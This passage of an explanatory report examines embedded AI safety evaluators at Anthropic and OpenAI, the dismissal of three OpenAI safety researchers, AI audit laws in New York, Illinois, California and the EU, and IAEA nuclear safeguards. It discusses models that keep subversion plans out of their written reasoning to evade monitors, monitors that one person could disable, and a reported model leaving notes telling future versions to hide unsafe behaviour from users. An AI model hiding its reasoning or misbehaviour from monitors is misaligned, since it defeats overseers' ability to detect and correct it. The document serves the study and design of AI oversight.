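In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and letting them publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that his company would do the same. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes him as committing to "employee-like access".

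This standard is vague because employees have very different access. An engineer on the training team can read code that a lawyer can't, but not the contracts the lawyer works on. Most employees can, however, ask a colleague a question without getting the company's approval.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 September that the company had since published four areas for assessment and seven principles, which included time to fix findings before publication. Delaying publication is reasonable when the finding is a security hole that an attacker could use, but when it concerns how a company makes decisions, the delay would mostly let the company announce that it had already solved the problem.

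Negotiations over the terms were harder. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control, and one said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said that it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

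The companies' main worry was that embedded staff might carry trade secrets to a rival. One measure under discussion would have barred evaluators from working inside two companies at once, which seems reasonable. Under another, the company's employees would have watched the evaluators work. That would protect secrets, but few people would tell an outsider something awkward with a colleague watching.

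### METR's fuller design

In October, METR proposed a way to assess a developer's AI agents for misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions. According to Mother Jones, assessors would try to establish the worst plausible outcomes. Under the proposal, assessors running experiments on unreleased models would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools.

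Assessors with access to the training code could test an explanation of why a model misbehaves by changing part of the training and seeing whether the behaviour changes. The August investigators couldn't do this for the model behind most of the attack.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR also wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Openness about these limits is the easiest of the requests for a company to grant, and it prevents a common misreading. If assessors write that they found no sabotage but saw only one training run, readers know not to apply the finding to other runs.

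OpenAI later described METR's design as a "broad survey of misalignment". The main advantage of such a survey over an audit of a fixed list of claims is that it can find problems nobody had thought to ask about. But it also requires a company to give assessors access to many systems that will turn out to be irrelevant, and most of what those systems contain would interest a competitor.

### What Anthropic has put in place

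Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

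METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto the findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

This goes well beyond METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including an internal survey of how staff used its models. METR didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. An embedded team can ask to see such a survey, find out who answered it, and talk to some of the respondents.

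Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. The lack of access to architecture could matter a great deal, because METR's argument in the Frontier Risk Report that monitoring works depended crucially on it. If a newer design let a model reason at length without writing anything down, monitors that read its written reasoning would miss much of what they are meant to detect. METR could still test what the model can do without written reasoning, but it would have to rely on Anthropic's description of the design.

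METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio is in the first tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review. This gives a new evaluator a chance to show it can keep secrets, but it also means the company decides whether to expand the evaluator's access and rights just after reading the evaluator's review of its work.

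### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two organisations that study the behaviour and inner workings of AI models, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | Question | Material from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
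| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and would its safeguards detect this? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and behaviour that they flagged |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its monitors miss? | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records, all from that run |
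| Transluce | How good and how complete are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Selected models, the tests and their results, and documents from the safety case |
| Goodfire | What do the models' internals reveal during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that score well. It is sensible for METR to examine this process because a model rewarded for cheating learns to cheat. METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in outline on a broader test of OpenAI's monitors, but not on its scope.

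Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce has six weeks. Both sides intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results influence decisions to release a model.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo removes something, it can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. According to Mowshowitz, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Such a rule would have prevented publication of results about the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

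Goodfire's work is closer to consultancy. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the work's "primary audience" is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an outsider should probably not count it as an audit.

These terms fall well short of what Altman promised. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than METR's proposal. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply to critics, which is that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Lama Ahmad, its head of frontier assurances, says the assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for key safety claims.

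Limited access can be enough to answer a narrow question. METR may learn more about one training run by searching that run's records freely than by spending the same time looking around the whole company. But Mowshowitz notes that none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. Checking this is central to an AAL-2 audit, and assessors with an employee's access would almost certainly learn something about it.

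### How the restrictions create blind spots

Apollo may interview only employees whom OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest names. The assessors must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees at all. She thinks such conversations matter because employees can point out what assessors are missing.

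A company can have good reasons for a list like this. For example, some employees know a lot about trade secrets and little about safety. OpenAI also says that assessors can ask to add people, but they can ask only for people they have heard of. The person with the most useful objection to a safety test may be a junior engineer who isn't named in any of the documents.

Von Arx also complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message each other. An employee in an interview knows that an assessor is listening, but a message from the week of a decision shows what people thought before they had any reason to explain themselves. If an engineer wrote in June that a test was broken and the company cited the test in July, the message would be better evidence than an interview in November that someone at the company already knew about the problem.

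Full access to a company's chat would also expose personal conversations, customer matters and a lot of research unrelated to the assessment. The company could limit this by letting assessors search only certain channels, or by having an outside lawyer remove private material first. Either would be slower than giving assessors full access, but better than giving them none.

Apollo can't publish what it learns in discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and employees' mistakes. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

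When assessors ask the company to confirm something, they reveal what they have heard. If Apollo has spoken to eight people and only two of them worked on the system in question, OpenAI can make a good guess about who told Apollo. An employee who expects this may decide to say nothing.

Apollo's assignment also shows how one weak finding can spread to others. It will assess four claims:

- Training didn't give models an incentive to subvert OpenAI's controls.
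- Strong tests don't bring out subversion.
- Models haven't attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

The evidence for the second and third claims is only as good as the evidence for the fourth. Suppose models attempted subversion five times during internal use, and the monitors had a 30% chance of catching each attempt. If those chances were independent, the monitors would miss all five about 17% of the time. But if the models had learned to keep such plans out of their written reasoning, the monitors might miss every attempt for the same reason, and a clean record would be very weak evidence that no attempts had occurred.

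Some evidence already counts against the first claim. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, by OpenAI's own account, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. But Apollo can examine only the agreed claims, models and periods, so it could confirm all four claims for one model while a similar problem in another went unexamined.

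OpenAI can also withhold material because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it has promised not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable. That promise helps, but most evidence about how a company trains its models is commercially sensitive, so assessors would have trouble telling whether the company withheld a damaging record for a legitimate reason or to hide it.

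Because the work is divided among four assessors, nobody sees all the evidence, which is the usual weakness of a split audit. METR might find a kind of cheating in the training records that OpenAI's alignment tests don't cover, while Transluce is separately trying to work out what those tests leave out. None of the four is assigned to combine the evidence, so the assessors would have to be free to share their findings with each other.

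### The three dismissals

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces Korbak's account, in which OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. He says that talking to METR was his job, and he believes OpenAI actually dismissed him because he had warned for months that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

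Balesni gives a similar account in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. The three also published a letter urging OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside assessors.

OpenAI rejects this version. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company says that an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. The company said it agreed with the letter's recommendations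 and remained committed to embedded assessors.

An outsider can't tell who is right. OpenAI hasn't published what the three shared or which rule they broke. It may have legal reasons for saying little about former employees, and the researchers have an interest in how people see their departure. But both sides agree that communication with an outside safety organisation was at least part of the case.

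The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right. Someone who doesn't know which message led to a colleague losing his job has a good reason to send none. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Balesni says that former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry about searches of their personal phones. This account is second-hand and comes from a party to the dispute, but some of them probably do feel that way.

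Assessors will therefore hear less, and silence from the staff will be weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose ten employees know about a serious problem and each independently has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an assessor. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

| Employees who know of the problem and can talk to assessors | Each has a 20% chance of mentioning it | Each has a 5% chance |
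|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 40% |
| 2 | 36% | 10% |

The percentages for individual employees are invented, and the chances wouldn't really be independent, because fear tends to affect everyone at once. But fear and a list of approved interviewees clearly make each other worse. With both, the assessors in this example would hear about the problem one time in ten. Otherwise, they could truthfully report that no employee had raised it.

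OpenAI could repair some of the damage by publishing a list of what employees may tell assessors without asking permission, and by promising not to punish them for it. It would then have to honour both the first time an employee told assessors something that embarrassed the company.

### What a long stay adds

On a short visit, assessors mostly see records of past events. Assessors who stay for months can watch people make decisions, including which options they reject and never write down. They can also go back to someone with a better question, much as the August investigators learned more by returning twice.

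A longer stay also makes assessors more likely to be present for a rare event. Suppose managers waive a safety rule at random, once every ten weeks on average, and leave no record that an outsider would recognise. The chance of at least one waiver during a stay of t weeks is 1 − e^(−t/10), which is about 8% for six days, 45% for Transluce's six weeks and 82% for Apollo's four months. The assessors still have to notice the waiver, which they probably won't if they can't read messages, attend meetings or talk to the people involved.

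METR's test of the monitors at Anthropic is the best example so far of what working inside a company can add. METR might have learned from written answers which monitors existed, but it would hardly have learned that one person could disable or fool them with modest effort. An Anthropic employee initiated the exercise, separately from the risk assessment. People tend to make such offers to outsiders they know and trust, and building that trust takes time.

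Six people are still very few for a company of this size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that METR's team will spend most of its time keeping up with its reading. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors in large banks, and Krell replies that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and methods developed over decades. He works for a security vendor, so he may be inclined to think that companies need more security testing. But his point about reading seems right, so METR should probably publish a list of what it had no time to examine.

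### Dependence on the host

Embedded assessors depend on the company for their desks, laptops and access to everything they study, and usually for an invitation to come back. After four months of getting to know the people whose work they judge, they may find it harder to write that one of those people was careless. They may also start to share the company's view of which risks are realistic. Either can happen without dishonesty, and the assessors might not notice.

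Financial ties can add to the problem. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should be financially and operationally independent of it. Its first embedded evaluator was Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and that Accenture and Anthropic have had a joint business group since December 2025.

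Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, so it may pass the test of financial dependence. But it also does better when Anthropic does better, which is a different and probably more serious conflict of interest. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a test that Faculty's arrangement would fail. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that more than 200 researchers had signed a letter calling for fully independent evaluations, broad access and protection from retaliation.

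Anthropic was also discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own funding. The company would then pay no fee, but the nonprofits would still have to raise the money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model for this work. METR relies on donors, which leaves it freer than a consultancy to offend a company. But its work also depends on access that only the companies can give, and it could do much less with its donations if a company ended that access.

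Public accounts of OpenAI's agreements describe access in much more detail than pay. OpenAI's announcement does include rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cool-off periods. An assessor who hopes to work at the company soon has a reason to be lenient, so a waiting period should help if it is long enough to make the job uncertain.

Having several assessors would reduce a company's influence over any one of them, but only if the company couldn't easily replace a critical assessor with a friendlier one. In 2026 both companies chose their own evaluators. Paying assessors from a pooled fund and having someone other than the company choose them would remove much of the financial pressure. The company would still control building access and logins, and under a voluntary agreement it could decline to renew either.

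## Audits and inspections required by law

A company can refuse an assessor under a voluntary agreement, but a law can make audits compulsory. New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded. The city's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use certain software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Hiring software is far easier to audit than an AI company, so problems with this law suggest that more ambitious laws would face worse ones.

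### What the auditor calculates

The required work is mostly arithmetic. If the software picks candidates, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If it scores candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest group's rate. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

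US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the "four-fifths rule". Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms that employers don't have to take any specific action after a bad result, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

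Employers normally supply the data, which are records of how the software treated real applicants. An auditor can pool records from several employers, and an employer can rely on the result if it contributed some of the data or is using the software for the first time. Pooling can hide a large disparity at one employer. Suppose an employer sets the software's threshold so that 50 of its 100 male applicants advance but only 10 of its 100 female applicants do, a ratio of 0.2. If the pool also includes 4,900 men and 4,900 women from other employers, and half of each group advanced, the audit will report a ratio of 0.98.

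If there are too few real records, the auditor can use test data, for which the department has set no requirements. The auditor can also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

The required audit doesn't cover age, disability or pregnancy, or the decisions that managers make after the software has ranked the candidates. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the software picks people who can do the job. The scoring rate may also fail to show that a group is being excluded, because an employer that interviews only the top 5% of candidates could reject almost everyone in a group whose ratio at the median looks fine.

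*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules also don't specify how the auditor gets access to the software or what evidence to collect. An auditor could calculate every ratio from a spreadsheet without seeing the software run. Most employers lease the software from vendors, which have no duties under the law. *Null Compliance* reports that employers and their auditors typically can't examine a vendor's system or its training data.

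### What 116 audits revealed

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 published reports. About 16% of the reports used test data. In at least one case, the auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results reflect the generator rather than the hiring software.

Missing data was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the calculations left those applicants out. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9, but another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If those 50 were all women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 45/150, or 0.3, and the ratio would be 0.6. If all 50 were women who advanced, the ratio would be about 1.27. In general, if s of a group's n known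 members advance and x other applicants' group is unknown, the group's true rate lies between s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x).

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That assumes the unknown applicants all belonged to one group, which the researchers acknowledge is unlikely. If the unknown applicants were split among the groups in the same way as the known ones, the figure falls to 28%.

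Some audits contained mistakes that a reader could spot without any access. Since the law compares each group with the most successful one, no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits included one that did. In some tables, the selection rate didn't equal the number selected divided by the number who applied.

### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how well the city had enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the city's department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. If all 17 were real violations and included the one the department found, the department caught about 6% of them.

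Nobody has established that all 17 were violations. But both teams were reviewing audits that the companies had published, so a lack of access is unlikely to explain the gap. The department didn't use the workbook it had for these reviews or consult the city's technology office.

The department also relied on complaints to find violations, but three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right place. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and says it will interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their software where appropriate.

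The 32 companies had at least published something. *Null Compliance* reports that 155 student investigators searched for audits from 391 employers five months after enforcement began. They found audits from 18 (about 5%) and the notices that the law requires for job applicants from 13.

The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use such software. Others may have decided that the law doesn't cover them, which is an easy decision to reach because the law applies only if the employer relies on the software alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other judgments. Two employers could use identical software and have different legal duties, depending on how each describes its own hiring process. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether there should have been one, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

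An employer might also commission an audit, dislike the result and keep it private. The fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, whereas a published ratio of 0.5 could help applicants win a discrimination case that costs the employer much more. Published results are therefore probably better than average. The law requires an audit only from employers who admit that they need one, and nobody has a list of the others.

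### Illinois: an annual audit from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, requires audits of developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenues above $500 million, including affiliates' revenues, in the previous year, so a leading AI company can't plausibly claim to be too small to be covered. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, contrasts the Act with the otherwise similar laws in California and New York State, which don't require an independent audit.

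From 1 January 2028, these developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a policy for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Each developer must also hire an independent auditor every year.

The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. This clearly covers documents, but less clearly the models. The Act gives the auditor no explicit right to run tests, interview staff or arrive unannounced. It mentions the developer's premises only as a place where the developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material, possibly without taking notes or making copies. Under these restrictions, an auditor would have trouble comparing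 a list of models with months of computing records.

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the internal controls in detail. The report must also describe the methods and the kinds of information reviewed, and the lead auditor signs it. The Act refers to generally accepted auditing standards but doesn't specify whether the audit should provide limited or reasonable assurance. Two auditors could reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of work, and readers would have to study the section on methods to notice.

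The Act limits the audit to its section on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements, although Skadden describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations generally. The duty to report a serious incident to the state within 72 hours is in a different section, so an auditor would look at incidents mainly through the developer's own policy on responding to them.

Developers choose and pay their auditors. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. A developer therefore can't offer to pay more for a favorable audit, but it can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the rule would exclude a consultancy that runs a joint business group with the developer.

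Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with redactions and send the redacted version to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as confidentiality allows. The developer may redact the report on the same grounds even when officials ask to see it. Another clause keeps secret any unredacted reports that officials hold, so the legislature evidently expected officials to obtain some, but the text does not make clear how they could require a developer to provide one.

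A developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about following its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The wording isn't limited to public statements, so it probably covers what a developer tells its auditor. If so, those statements improve on ordinary written representations, because the people who sign them have to consider how a court might judge them. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless report.

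The Act also protects certain safety employees who report dangers or violations to the state, to federal authorities, or to people with authority inside the company. That list doesn't include auditors, so an employee who answers an auditor's question frankly may have less protection under the Act than one who calls the Attorney General, although other whistleblower laws may help. This seems a serious omission after the dismissals at OpenAI.

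### California: auditors without a duty to hire them

In September 2026, California enacted two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, according to the official summary reproduced on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

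The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". The summary of the final law includes no requirement that a developer hire a verification organisation or admit one to its premises, so the contract between them would presumably determine what the organisation can see. As an incentive for developers, an early draft would have made courts presume, in lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model, that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side showed otherwise. The summary of the final law contains no such provision. That is probably for the best, because a weak audit would have protected the developer from the people its model harmed.

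These laws may still be useful. New York has no list of approved auditors, and Illinois requires "demonstrated competence" without naming anyone to judge it. A register would at least let a state remove an auditor who invents data, if the rules allow for removal.

California could also go further. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to report in November 2026 on whether the state should require embedded evaluators at companies developing the most powerful systems, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The group was also to advise on whether the state should set standards for what counts as an adequate audit.

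### The European Commission as inspector

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes the European Commission the regulator of general-purpose AI models, which include the models behind the leading chatbots. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over the documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, and any further information needed to check compliance.

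Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself if that information isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This could include the white-box access that outside evaluators have been asking for, though the Commission would have to justify the request. Neither article gives it a right to enter offices or data centres.

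The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and the developer has no say in the choice. This removes the concern, which applies to every privately hired auditor, that the evaluator may be lenient to win repeat business. The articles don't prescribe a form of conclusion or a level of assurance, because the evaluation is meant to help the Commission decide what to do next.

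Under Article 101, the maximum fine for false information is far higher than in Illinois, at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to incorrect, misleading or incomplete information, whether the developer was dishonest or negligent. Including incomplete information matters because leaving things out is the easiest way to mislead an inspector. But the Commission has to specify what it wants, so a developer that fully answers a narrow question hasn't given incomplete information.

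| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor may demand | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | No right of access in the official summary | Documents, information, and access to the model, including source code |
| Entry to premises | Only as a condition the developer may set for reading material | None in the official summary | None |
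| Form of conclusion | Whether the developer substantially complied, with an assessment of controls | None in the official summary | None prescribed |
| Who chooses the assessor | The developer, which also pays | The developer, if it wants one | The Commission |
| Maximum penalty for a false statement | $1 million, then $3 million | None in the official summary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

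A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the EU's AI Act, exempts a company's own model from these duties if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A research model that never leaves the laboratory might qualify. Illinois's SB 315 partly closes this gap by requiring a developer's framework to cover internal use, so the developer's auditor should at least ask about such models.

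### Following a policy and having a good one

Suppose a developer's framework requires two days of hacking tests before each release, and forbids release if the model completes more than 90% of the tasks. According to the records, staff tested the latest model for two days and it completed 71%. An auditor checking compliance would find nothing wrong. An auditor checking adequacy would have to ask whether two days is long enough, and whether a model that completes 71% of the tasks is already dangerous. Answering those questions would require testing the model and knowing something about how real attackers work.

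Illinois mostly requires the first kind of audit. In its framework, a developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the Act doesn't set those thresholds. The auditor may recommend ways to improve compliance but has no explicit duty to judge whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe.

This gives developers a reason to write vague policies. A company that promises two days of tests faces a penalty if it breaks that promise, but a promise of "appropriate testing" is almost impossible to break. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could loosen a threshold, release a model the next day, and publish the change weeks later, and the auditor would confirm that it had met the deadline.

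The ban on misleading statements narrows the gap somewhat, because it is in the section that the auditor has to check. If a developer claims that its safeguards reduce a risk to a low level, the auditor should ask whether that is true, though a cautious developer could avoid the question by claiming less.

There is a decent case for starting with compliance, since an auditor who judges a policy's adequacy without agreed criteria is only giving an opinion. If the policy is public and someone has confirmed that the company follows it, outside experts can debate whether it is adequate. But they need the published version to be specific enough for that debate, and developers may redact it.

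An analysis for the California State Assembly of an earlier version of SB 813 defined two kinds of audit, one for compliance with state law and one against an "advanced safety standard". The EU goes furthest, because under Article 93 the Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission therefore has to decide for itself how much risk is too much, and it will need people who can defend that decision against the developer's experts.

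### How much compulsion helps

The clearest advantage of a legal requirement is that a company can't quietly withdraw, as any of the four in METR's review could have done. From 2028, a large developer that skips the audit Illinois requires will be breaking the law.

Penalties help less than they might seem to. Suppose a false statement lets a developer release a model early and earn an extra $50 million, and there is a 30% chance that someone discovers the lie. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the expected penalty in Illinois is at most $300,000. The fine wouldn't deter the developer even if discovery were certain. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum would be $600 million, and the expected penalty up to $180 million. A lie would then be a bad bet whenever the chance of discovery was above about 8%, if the Commission imposed the full fine. (A developer caught lying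 might also lose customers or face lawsuits, which could cost more than either fine.)

However, a higher fine doesn't make discovery more likely. Even an auditor with a legal right to documents relies on the developer to provide them, and none of these laws gives auditors a dependable way to find a model that the developer left off its list or to reveal a model's hidden abilities.

Legal requirements may make some audits shallower. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. The New York audits support this, as nearly all of them covered only the groups that the law lists. The voluntary arrangement between METR and Anthropic already gives METR much more access than SB 315 guarantees. Once the Act applies, a developer under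 pressure to cut access could point out that the law requires only a reading room.

A legal duty to undergo audits does not make the auditor independent if the developer still does the hiring. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who was behind both of the state's auditor laws, says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this with bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool. A law could require that much more easily than it could stop auditors hired by developers from worrying about being hired again.

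New York's experience also suggests paying someone to check the auditors. Only a few developers are large enough to fall under SB 315, so Illinois could afford to have a second team repeat one audit a year, chosen at random after the first auditors had signed their reports. The second team would need the unredacted report and the materials the first team used, but the Act doesn't currently provide for either.

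## The record of nuclear inspections

The laws in Illinois, California and the EU do little to help an auditor if a company hides a model. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and admit inspectors, who check that none of it has gone into weapons. These checks, called safeguards, provide the longest record of inspecting parties that may be lying, and proposals for inspecting AI data centres borrow from them.

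### Amounts, deadlines and probabilities

An AI auditor usually can't say how big a violation would have to be for the audit to find it. The IAEA sets this threshold before it plans an inspection. In its 2022 safeguards glossary, the IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which allows for losses in manufacturing.

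The deadline for finding a diversion (the removal of material from peaceful use) depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into metal parts for a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert it into bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds | 8 kg | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months |
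| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium | 3 to 12 months |

Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. The conversion times are cautious estimates because they assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs.

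The IAEA also chooses a detection probability, commonly 20%, 50% or 90%, and works out how many items inspectors must check to reach it. Suppose a store holds 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. Someone would have to empty four of them to get 8 kg, and inspectors must check 88 containers to have a 90% chance of picking at least one of those four. If each container held 100 g, someone would have to empty 80, and checking six would be enough for the same chance.

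Instruments can miss a container that is only slightly short of material, so inspectors measure some of the containers in their sample more precisely. The agency can therefore state what size of violation it is looking for and roughly how likely its inspectors are to find one.

### How the methods support each other

Safeguards rely mainly on stocktaking. An operator adds the material it received during a period to what it had at the start, subtracts what it sent out, and compares the result with what is there at the end. The difference is the "material unaccounted for":

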